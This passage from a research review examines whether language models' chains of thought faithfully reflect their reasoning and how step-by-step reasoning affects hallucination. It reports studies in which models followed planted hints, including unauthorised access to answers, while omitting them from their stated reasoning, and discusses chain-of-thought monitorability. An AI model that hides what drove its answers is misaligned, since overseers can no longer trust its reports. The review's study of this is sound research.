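| A long argument for one option | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

With the black squares, Gemini sometimes wrote that its own calculation favoured (A) but that it should choose the marked option. After a wrongly labelled demonstration, it described the influence 49% of the time, against at most 2% for the ordinary models. But when a user simply replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model gave this as its reason for changing its answer. (Models also switch answers by chance on 1% to 5% of questions, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when there is a cue, so a few of these chains may have had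 no influence to report.)

Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers often train ordinary chat models with a reward model, which scores the whole response, while DeepSeek-R1 was mostly rewarded for correct final answers. When they had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it strongly preferred responses that left out the cue. Training with such a reward model would teach models to produce tidy arguments that omit the cue. The evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models developers actually used.

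Anthropic got less encouraging results in 2025 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The hints ranged from a professor's opinion to a note saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as the unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

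Anthropic also tried rewarding an earlier version of the Claude model for correct answers to hard maths and coding problems, which should have made it rely more on its chain of thought. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the company rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. They learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the answer may remove a reason to omit cues, as Chua and Evans propose, but it doesn't particularly encourage the model to mention them.

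Models differ widely in how often their stated reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested six kinds of hint on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did.

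Those percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which a user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Rates from different studies may therefore differ by ten points even if the models behave the same way.

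Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is a short summary. A keyword in the trace also doesn't prove that the model credited the hint. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

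For the strongest models, most of the evidence comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reviewed what three companies had published up to October 2026. Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, still record unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that the model's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not regularly report such results. Each company uses its own tests, so the results can't show which company's models are the most faithful or whether models are improving overall.

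### Yes to both questions, or No to both

A critic could object that ordinary prompts don't contain planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, and they asked similar pairs of questions about dates, places and lengths. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "Yes".

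In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it incorrectly answered "No" in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those chains of thought included the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In other pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film depending on which answer they were supporting.

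The paper's 2026 revision covers 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. It counts a pair as unfaithful only if three conditions hold. Accuracy on the two questions must differ by at least 50 percentage points, as when a model answers "No" ten times out of ten to one question and five times out of ten to its reverse. The model must also lean towards "Yes" or "No" by at least five points across all questions of that type, and the errors must go in the same direction as that lean.

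| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary mode | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

The last figure represents just two pairs. A workshop version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reported 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1, so the rates evidently depend heavily on the details of the test. When the researchers collected 100 responses to each question from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful.

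These rates are not directly comparable to the much higher ones from the hint tests, because the denominators differ. A hint test counts only the questions on which the hint changed the answer. If a hint changes 20% of a model's answers and the chain omits it in 75% of those cases, 15% of all answers have a hidden cause. The test with reversed questions counts every pair, and it detects a hidden cause only when the model contradicts itself. A model passes if it recalls the right answer both times and then writes a justification. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not as proof of it.

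The contradictions could also arise from faithful reasoning. Changing the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then base its answer on those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not settled the direction of causation. However, the errors are systematically biased in one direction, and simple probes of the hidden states could partly predict this bias before the model had written any reasoning.

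Studies of the network's internals can get closer to the causes. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum with something like a lookup table, while other parts did the addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. In another case, a model given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4 worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. This is direct evidence of rationalisation, but such tracing is laborious and covers only a few examples.

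### Fewer hallucinations, but harder to detect

Written steps can also interfere with software that looks for hallucinations. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight detectors that need no outside source of facts. They rely on three kinds of signal:

- Internal signals. A detector may treat an answer as doubtful if the model gave its tokens low probabilities, or if its hidden states or attention look unusual.
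- Disagreement. The model answers the same question several times, and answers that contradict each other count as suspect.
- The model's own assessment. The detector asks the model how certain it is, or whether its other answers support this one.

In a first experiment on multiple-choice questions, the signal was the probability of the chosen option. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The last two columns show the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

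| Questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with steps | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 67% | 88% | 78% | 70% |
| CommonsenseQA | 59% | 72% | 73% | 68% |
| MMLU | 55% | 77% | 72% | 64% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell by 4 to 9 points on the same datasets. The models also became much more confident. Without steps, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones, but after a chain of thought the wrong answers had high probabilities too. This is expected from next-token prediction, because once the chain ends with the conclusion that the answer is B, "B" is the likely next token whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability then mostly measures how clearly the chain points to an answer.

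The main experiment used four open models, three ways of prompting for steps, and four datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about obscure subjects), HaluEval and a set of news articles to summarise. Written steps usually made the answers more accurate. They lowered the detectors' AUROC in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. That is a clear tendency but far from a universal one, and the count includes small losses as well as large ones. (Results on TruthfulQA, which the researchers scored separately, were mixed.)

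A detector that asks the model whether its other answers support the one in question got worse in 68 of 96 combinations, while EigenScore, which measures how much repeated answers differ, got worse in 48. One model gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film. When it wrote out its steps, it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But when it answered repeatedly, the right film, *The Kentuckian*, still came up in 3 of 15 attempts, so disagreement among its answers was still a useful warning.

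Whether the steps are worth including depends on how many errors they prevent. Suppose a detector catches 60% of wrong answers without steps but only 45% with them. These rates are invented, but the error counts that follow are based on real accuracies. On ARC-Challenge, steps reduce the DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 326 to 121 per 1,000 questions, so undetected errors would fall from 130 to about 67. On TriviaQA, steps reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers only from 206 to 184 per 1,000, by the stricter of two scoring methods, so undetected errors would rise from 82 to 101. Steps are most likely to increase undetected errors on questions of plain fact, where they add little accuracy.

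These experiments used only open models, because many of the detectors need access to a model's internals. Most of the models had only 7 or 8 billion weights. The size of the loss in the frontier models of late 2026 is unknown.

### Whether readers trust the reasoning too much

People may trust a wrong answer too much if a chain of thought makes it look well supported. Barez and colleagues argue that this happens, especially in medicine and law, but they did not measure it, and a limited search found no experiment that measured it in readers.

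Researchers used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% rested central claims on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. This suggests that experts often take chains of thought at face value. It doesn't show how much patients or lawyers would trust them, or whether seeing the steps also helps people catch mistakes. Testing that would require showing people right and wrong answers, with and without the reasoning, and counting how often they accepted each.

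### Useful evidence without a complete account

A common objection to these results is that they hold the chain of thought to too high a standard. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people's explanations of their decisions also leave out many influences, and that writing down everything that affected an answer could take an enormous number of words. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* proposes treating the chain as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad can show where a calculation went wrong even if it doesn't record why a method was chosen.

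A model's written reasoning is most likely to reflect how it reached its answer when it cannot do the task without writing. A model that gives the right parity for a very long string of bits almost certainly used the running parities it wrote down, because it can't compute the answer in one pass through its layers. Following a professor's opinion takes no intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to write about it. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in its own study were not hard enough to require a chain, and that a model might be less able to omit its real reasoning on harder ones. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, too, the model depended most on its chain for algebra, where reasoning raised its accuracy by 15 points.

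But even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain can leave out something that influenced it. For example, a hint might decide which of two methods the model uses, and the chain could omit the hint even though every later step is genuine and essential. This hardly affects a check of the arithmetic, but it matters a great deal if the question is whether the model would have reached the same conclusion without the hint. Running the prompt again without the suspected influence is better evidence on that question than reading the chain.

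A task that requires a chain of thought in one model may not require it in the next. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought. Evidence that an older model had to write out its steps for a task therefore doesn't carry over to a newer one, and researchers would have to test the new model with its reasoning turned off.

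## Whether step-by-step reasoning increases or reduces invented facts

Written steps can make false answers harder to detect, and they can also change how many false answers a model gives. Studies disagree on whether the number rises or falls, partly because they use "reasoning" for three different changes: asking an ordinary model to write out steps, training a model until it writes long chains of thought unasked, and letting a reasoning model use more computation on each question. The table shows what a fair test of each change would keep the same.

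| What changes | What has to stay the same | Example of a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for steps | The model and the questions | One model with and without "Let's think step by step" |
| The developer trains the model to reason | The starting model, the questions and the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning |
| The model spends more computation per question | The trained model and the questions | One reasoning model at "high" and "max" effort |

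Many published comparisons change two variables at once. They also differ in what they count, and some score only the final answer and miss false claims in the reasoning. If a chain of thought makes 20 factual claims and each independently has a 2% chance of being false, there is a 33% chance that at least one is false. Step-by-step reasoning could therefore make final answers more accurate while adding false statements to the text that a user reads.

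### Recalling a fact and using it

Suppose the question is "In what year was the composer of *The Magic Flute* born?" To answer directly, a model has to identify Mozart and recall his birth year in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that Mozart composed the opera, his name becomes part of the input, and "1756" is a likely continuation of "Mozart was born in". Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, offer a similar explanation for the cases where reasoning made models more accurate on factual questions: it lets them put what they know into words before they answer. (Writing doesn't help with a fact that is missing from the weights, such as Kalai's birthday.)

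Reasoning in steps also lets a model check several candidate answers against the question. This helps when the model is better at recognising wrong answers than at avoiding them. GPT-4, for example, rejected most of its own false claims in a separate conversation.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a benchmark, TrapQA, to find errors that occur even though the model has the relevant facts. In one part, the model reads a description that fits two similar scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out, and has to name the other. For example, the description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, then state that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model can still answer "Einstein" because his name appears with relativity in so many texts.

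GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 such questions in eight configurations. In the version that depended most on recall, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many errors were on questions where the model got the deciding facts right when asked about them separately, so missing knowledge cannot have caused all of them.

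The other part of TrapQA consists of 500 everyday choices with a tempting wrong option. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. Hu and colleagues call these mistakes hallucinations too, but looking up facts would not correct them, so they are closer to reasoning errors.

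Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of mistake with a version of the Bayesian account of in-context learning. They prove that the shortcut answer is more probable than the right one if the association behind it was sufficiently more frequent in training. But the proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two associations. Suppose the training text favours Einstein over Fermi by 20 to 1, and the last sentence of the description is 100 times as likely to be about Fermi. An ordinary Bayesian update would change the odds to 5 to 1 in Fermi's favour, but under their assumption the odds stay at 20 to 1 in Einstein's. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the deciding fact, but doesn't explain why the model ignores it. A model would be less likely to ignore that fact if it wrote it down and compared each name with it.

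### Asking for steps in medicine

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that asking for steps reduces hallucinations. It covers 11 models, seven general and four specialised in medicine, on seven tasks. Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question reduced hallucinations by a statistically significant amount in 86.4% of comparisons. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the reductions, but the improvement was large for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models. Its accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, which means that asking for steps removed over three quarters of its errors.

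The tasks come from Med-HALT, the medical benchmark mentioned earlier. Some of its questions are nonsense, some list no correct option, and some come with a suggested answer that may be wrong. A model can detect these problems by working through the question. Other tasks ask for the web address of a research article with a given title, which nobody can work out by reasoning.

Two features of the study make it harder to tell how many invented facts the steps prevented. Its definition of hallucination includes logically inconsistent answers, so some of the improvement may have been in reasoning rather than factual accuracy. Its scoring also does little to reward caution. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a quarter of a point, so by the threshold formula given earlier, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%, as it is even for a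 random guess among four options.

Physicians also examined the models' responses to difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or the order of events, not to gaps in knowledge. Like the TrapQA results, this suggests that models often have the facts they need. But the researchers chose the 20 cases because they were hard to reason about, so that share would probably be lower for simple factual questions.

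Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, reached nearly the opposite result. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text, such as patient records and online consultations, in nine languages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models and raised the scores of the other 13 by at most 2.2 points. The best models lost little (GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3), while weaker models tended to lose more.

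Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores more on questions where the model wrote more. To account for question difficulty, Wu and colleagues compared each long response with a direct answer to the same question. Direct answers also scored lower on those questions, but by much less, so difficulty explains only part of the loss. The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record, which suggests that steps do less harm when they are based on the record.

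None of those scores measures hallucinations directly. To count them, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 read the chains of thought for three difficult tasks, two on diagnosis and one on predicting whether a patient would die. It found claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains, and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. A typical mistake was to treat a patient's past illness as a current one. A clinical expert checked a sample and agreed with 97% of o3's hallucination warnings, so few were false alarms, but this check didn't measure how many hallucinations o3 missed.

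The two medical studies conflict less than they seem to, because their tasks differ. Med-HALT mostly contains exam-style questions, while many of the clinical tasks ask a model to find a phrase in a record and copy it in a fixed format. Reasoning steps add little to such tasks, as one would expect from Sprague and colleagues' survey of 110 papers, and they give the model more chances to get the format wrong. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues used only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time, so the other models must have given invalid responses fairly often. The comparison is also a weak test of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which lost 2.1 points, because they write steps whether or not the prompt asks for them.

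### Training a model to reason

Developers' own results from 2025 also differed. DeepSeek reported that reasoning training had improved R1's score on SimpleQA, while OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1, its less powerful predecessor. To find out why, Yao and colleagues grouped reasoning models by whether developers had trained them with fine-tuning on long chains of thought (usually written by a stronger model), reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. For six reasoning models, the table gives the accuracy of the ordinary model used for comparison, then that of the reasoning model.

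| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both methods | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
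| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with both methods improved on both benchmarks. All eight trained with only one method got worse on average, one of them by just 0.4 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the whole training process.

Their reading of the chains suggests two reasons. Models trained with only one method often repeated the same flawed idea in different words. Those trained only by reinforcement learning also tended to give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. MiMo's 30-point drop on TriviaQA may therefore come more from broken output than from lost knowledge. The probabilities these models gave their answers also poorly predicted whether the answers were right. A probe of hidden states became worse at predicting errors in these models, but better in models trained with both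 methods.

These results cover only accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 got about five more SimpleQA questions right per 100 than the ordinary model did, but it could also have got more wrong if it declined to answer less often. Some of the comparisons also mix up the three changes. For Qwen3-32B, the "ordinary model" is the same trained model with its reasoning switched off, so the gain comes from extra computation rather than training. Companies used both methods for their flagship models, while several of the others were research experiments or small copies of a larger model, so part of the difference may come from the amount and quality of training.

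Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* contrasts Yao and colleagues' result with that of Li and Ng (2025), who found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucinations even after fine-tuning. Another survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), concludes from several studies that reasoning models do better on complex tasks but can hallucinate more than ordinary models on simple ones.

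### Inventing tools

Many models can call tools, which are programs for tasks such as searching the web or looking up the time. A model can hallucinate by calling a tool that doesn't exist and even making up the tool's output. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning makes this more likely, using 296 tools in two kinds of request. In one, the user asks for a named tool, such as "get_restaurant_address", but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

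No request can be fulfilled, so the model should always point out that the tool is missing. Yin and colleagues' hallucination rate is the share of all responses in which the model invented a tool or misused the one it had. The rate used in *AA-Omniscience* leaves out right answers, but there are none here, so the two rates are equivalent.

| Model | Version | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
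| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to use tools without writing steps | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to write steps, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The most informative comparison is between the two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Both learned from the same data with the same reward, but only one had to write steps, and it invented tools far more often. Yin and colleagues also trained the model on only the maths problems in GSM8K, which involve no tools, and hallucinations still rose as training went on. The version that wrote steps scored 59.8% on a test of following instructions, against 62.4% for the original, so a general loss of the ability to follow instructions doesn't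 explain the result.

However, the version that wrote steps also learned its task much better. Its score on the tool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the version without steps reached only 0.28. The increase in hallucinations could therefore come from the steps themselves, or from a stronger habit of using tools that the steps helped the model acquire. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the versions at a point in training when their task scores are equal.

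The effect of switching reasoning on is less certain. For Qwen3-8B with no tools, hallucinations rose from about 12 to 16 in 296 requests, which could easily be chance. The only increase clearly too large to be chance was the same model's with an irrelevant tool, from about 107 to 168. The prompt may also have contributed to that increase, because it included an instruction for reasoning models to think first and "then conduct function calling", which means using a tool.

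To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after training on maths. The hidden states for maths problems barely changed, but those for tool requests, which were not part of that training, changed a good deal, mainly in the early and middle layers. Hallucinations increased alongside this change, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

Yin and colleagues also tried two remedies on the version that wrote steps. Telling the model not to use tools outside the list lowered the hallucination rate when no tools were available only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The pairs included cases where the model should use a tool, so the drop in score was not simply due to training that always rewarded refusal. They conclude that reducing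 hallucinations unavoidably makes the model less useful, which is a lot to infer from one training method on one model with 7 billion weights.

### Declining questions about things that don't exist

A model that has learned to produce an answer may produce one even when there is nothing to know. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this with 62,411 invented concepts. Its software made terms by combining parts of real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It made names of events and institutions by joining common patterns to rarer words, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human". It kept only names that never occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. As in the tool test, the right response is always to decline, so the hallucination rate is the share of responses that didn't decline.

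They ran the whole benchmark on six ordinary open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. The models failed to decline 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The second question implies that the concept is real, and the models often answered as if it were. Failure rates varied even more between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

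On smaller parts of the benchmark, reasoning models were often more likely than small ordinary models to answer when they should have declined. The same was true of larger models and models specialised in medicine or law, so reasoning may not be the cause.

The benchmark also treats any information about an invented concept as a hallucination, which is too strict in some cases. For example, one of its terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model could explain the phrase sensibly without making anything up. A low hallucination rate may also partly reflect a general tendency to decline questions, because Jung and Gonen found that models that declined more invented concepts also tended to decline more real ones.

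Reasoning models can learn to decline to answer. Both OpenAI models in the earlier SimpleQA comparison are reasoning models, yet gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and o4-mini almost none. What developers reward matters, as does whether they train a model to reason. Jackson and colleagues point out that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention.

### Spending more computation on a question

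Longer chains of reasoning help little when a reasoning model already knows the answer or is good at declining to answer. When it doesn't know, they can do harm. For example, gpt-oss-20b guessed the year of an honour and supported the guess with invented details. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that extra computation does not reliably make factual answers more accurate.

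Current results for Claude Fable 5.2 show how small the effect can be. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, lists the model at several effort settings. It gives the share of right answers and a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Subtracting the net score from the right answers gives the number of wrong ones:

| Effort setting | Right | Net score | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
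|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77 | 64 | 13 | 10 |
| Extra high | 78 | 65 | 13 | 9 |
| Max | 79 | 67 | 12 | 9 |

Raising the reasoning setting from high to max produced two more right answers per 100 questions. The published scores are rounded, so the difference of one wrong answer may not be real. For this model, at these settings, more reasoning neither caused nor prevented many false answers. The high setting already allows a lot of reasoning, so the comparison can't show what the first few steps contribute.

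### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The benchmark's latest results also show how far apart two good models can be. By net score, Claude Fable 5.2 is the best model listed. But of the 21 questions in 100 that it doesn't get right, it answers about 12 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. The lowest rates, about 4% each, belong to two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. (Version 1.1 calculates the rate as before.)

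No Gemini model is among the top three by net score in the published figures, so Carbon's net score can't be above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon therefore gives at most about 65 right answers and at most about 4 wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable gives 79 right and 12 wrong. Someone who can check the answers may prefer Fable, while someone who can't may be better off with Carbon.

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. With only 1.7 billion weights, it can't store much information about law, medicine and engineering, so it presumably gets this result by declining most questions.

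Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first version in November 2025, the leading model, Claude 4.1 Opus, gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, and according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero. Fable's score of 67 understates the progress since then because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

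Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private and publishes others, which could end up in training data. Across 86 models, the average net score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the score on the private ones.

Progress on invented references is even clearer. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference. In a commentary with the same title, the biologist Turner (2026) summarizes the data as showing that the best current models invent references at a rate at or close to zero.

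Queen and Zou retested this finding and 49 other widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each experiment on models from a set of 20, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to show how the effect changed with release date. They then compared the trend's value for September 2026 with the original effect.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
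|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the original effect or less) | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

The verdict describes the trend across models, so an expired finding can still be true of some of them. Queen and Zou note that some models still make up references. A fifth of the original effect for invented references would be 11%, which would be a serious problem in a literature review. Anyone who relies on a particular model would therefore need to test it.

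Most of the findings they tested had disappeared or weakened considerably within 15 months of publication, which is a reason for caution about much of the evidence on reasoning and hallucination. The two medical studies, Yao and colleagues' comparison and *The Reasoning Trap* all date from 2025, and the last two mostly used open models with at most 70 billion weights. The retest also can't show that reasoning caused the improvement in references, because newer models differ from GPT-3.5 in size, data and training as well as reasoning ability.

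Models that grade answers now favour their own output more than they did in the original study. This could bias hallucination benchmarks, many of which use a model as the grader. In *PhantomBench*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded itself and other Gemini models. The risk of bias there is probably small, because the grader only had to decide whether a response declined the question, and it agreed with human graders at least as well as they agreed with each other. The risk would be greater where the grader has to judge whether a long answer is well supported.

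Models invent facts about niche subjects and make up software packages less than they used to, but they still do both. They have often seen too little text on these topics to recall the right answer, so longer reasoning has less knowledge to draw on. Searching the web or the official list of packages would provide the missing information.

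## Why generalising and avoiding false statements can conflict

A language model is useful largely because it can go beyond its training text. It can add two numbers whose sum appears in no document, or summarise a letter that someone wrote this morning. It does this by applying patterns it has learned to cases it hasn't seen. This works for sums because they follow a rule, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so a model that guesses the date will nearly always be wrong. Some researchers conclude that generalising and hallucinating are the same process, so a model can't do less of one without losing some of the other. Versions of this claim range from a matter of definition to theorems with strict assumptions.

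### Filling a table of sentences

*'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* (Wong, 2025) gives the simplest version. Suppose every sentence has three words. Each possible sentence then has its own cell in a three-dimensional table (a tensor), and the training text marks a few of the cells. During training, the model learns which third word follows each two-word beginning in the text. It learns nothing directly about other beginnings, but it still computes probabilities for the words that follow them, which completes the table. Wong calls a new sentence an artifact if the model gives its last word a probability of at least 95%.

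Some artifacts are useful. After "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese", a model may also complete the ungrammatical "mouse eat" with "cheese", which is probably what the user wants. But if the text lists Jack and Jill as siblings, and Jane and John as siblings, the same pattern may lead the model to treat Jack and John as siblings, though they could be strangers. Wong argues that a model can't distinguish good artifacts from bad ones because the two cases have the same mathematical structure.

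Wong trained a very small transformer on 400 sets of random three-word sentences. It produced roughly 5 to 20 artifacts for every training sentence. In a second test, 165 models of different sizes learned the same 29 sentences. Smaller models produced more artifacts, probably because they had to fit the data with simpler patterns, but even the larger ones produced more than ten for every training sentence.

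So tiny models fill gaps confidently and often. The experiments can't show how many of a real model's artifacts would be true, because random sentences have no rule to discover. A real corpus also describes thousands of families, from which a model could learn that sibling pairs don't carry over to other people. Wong accepts that contrary examples would prevent an artifact, but doubts that any corpus has enough of them for every case. But a model may not need one for every case, because it could generalise about which kinds of gap to leave unfilled.

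Wong also concedes that the slogan is "vacuously true" if both words mean predictions outside the training set. A similar problem affects one of the main mathematical theories of hallucination, the Kalai–Vempala framework. As *Innovation* (2026) describes it, the framework counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. By that standard, the new network algorithm from GPT-6.2 Astra would be a hallucination. The conflict then follows from the definition alone, and it concerns false statements only if researchers judge truth by something other than the training text.

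### When a common pattern hides a rare one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, judged answers by whether they were right. They asked OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The model had followed the condition "AI scientists" and ignored the condition "female". In errors like this, the ignored condition was usually much rarer in the training data than its alternative.

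To control how rare a condition was, the researchers fine-tuned five models on invented facts, such as events in future years. For every example with the rare condition, the training set had between 10 and 100 with the common one. They then measured each model's relative hallucination rate, which is how often it gives the common answer to the rare question divided by how often it gives the common answer to the common question, where that answer is correct. If a model gives the common answer to 45% of rare questions and 90% of common ones, its relative rate is 50%.

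| Model | Dates, 10 to 1 | Dates, 100 to 1 | Places, 10 to 1 | Places, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 74.4% |
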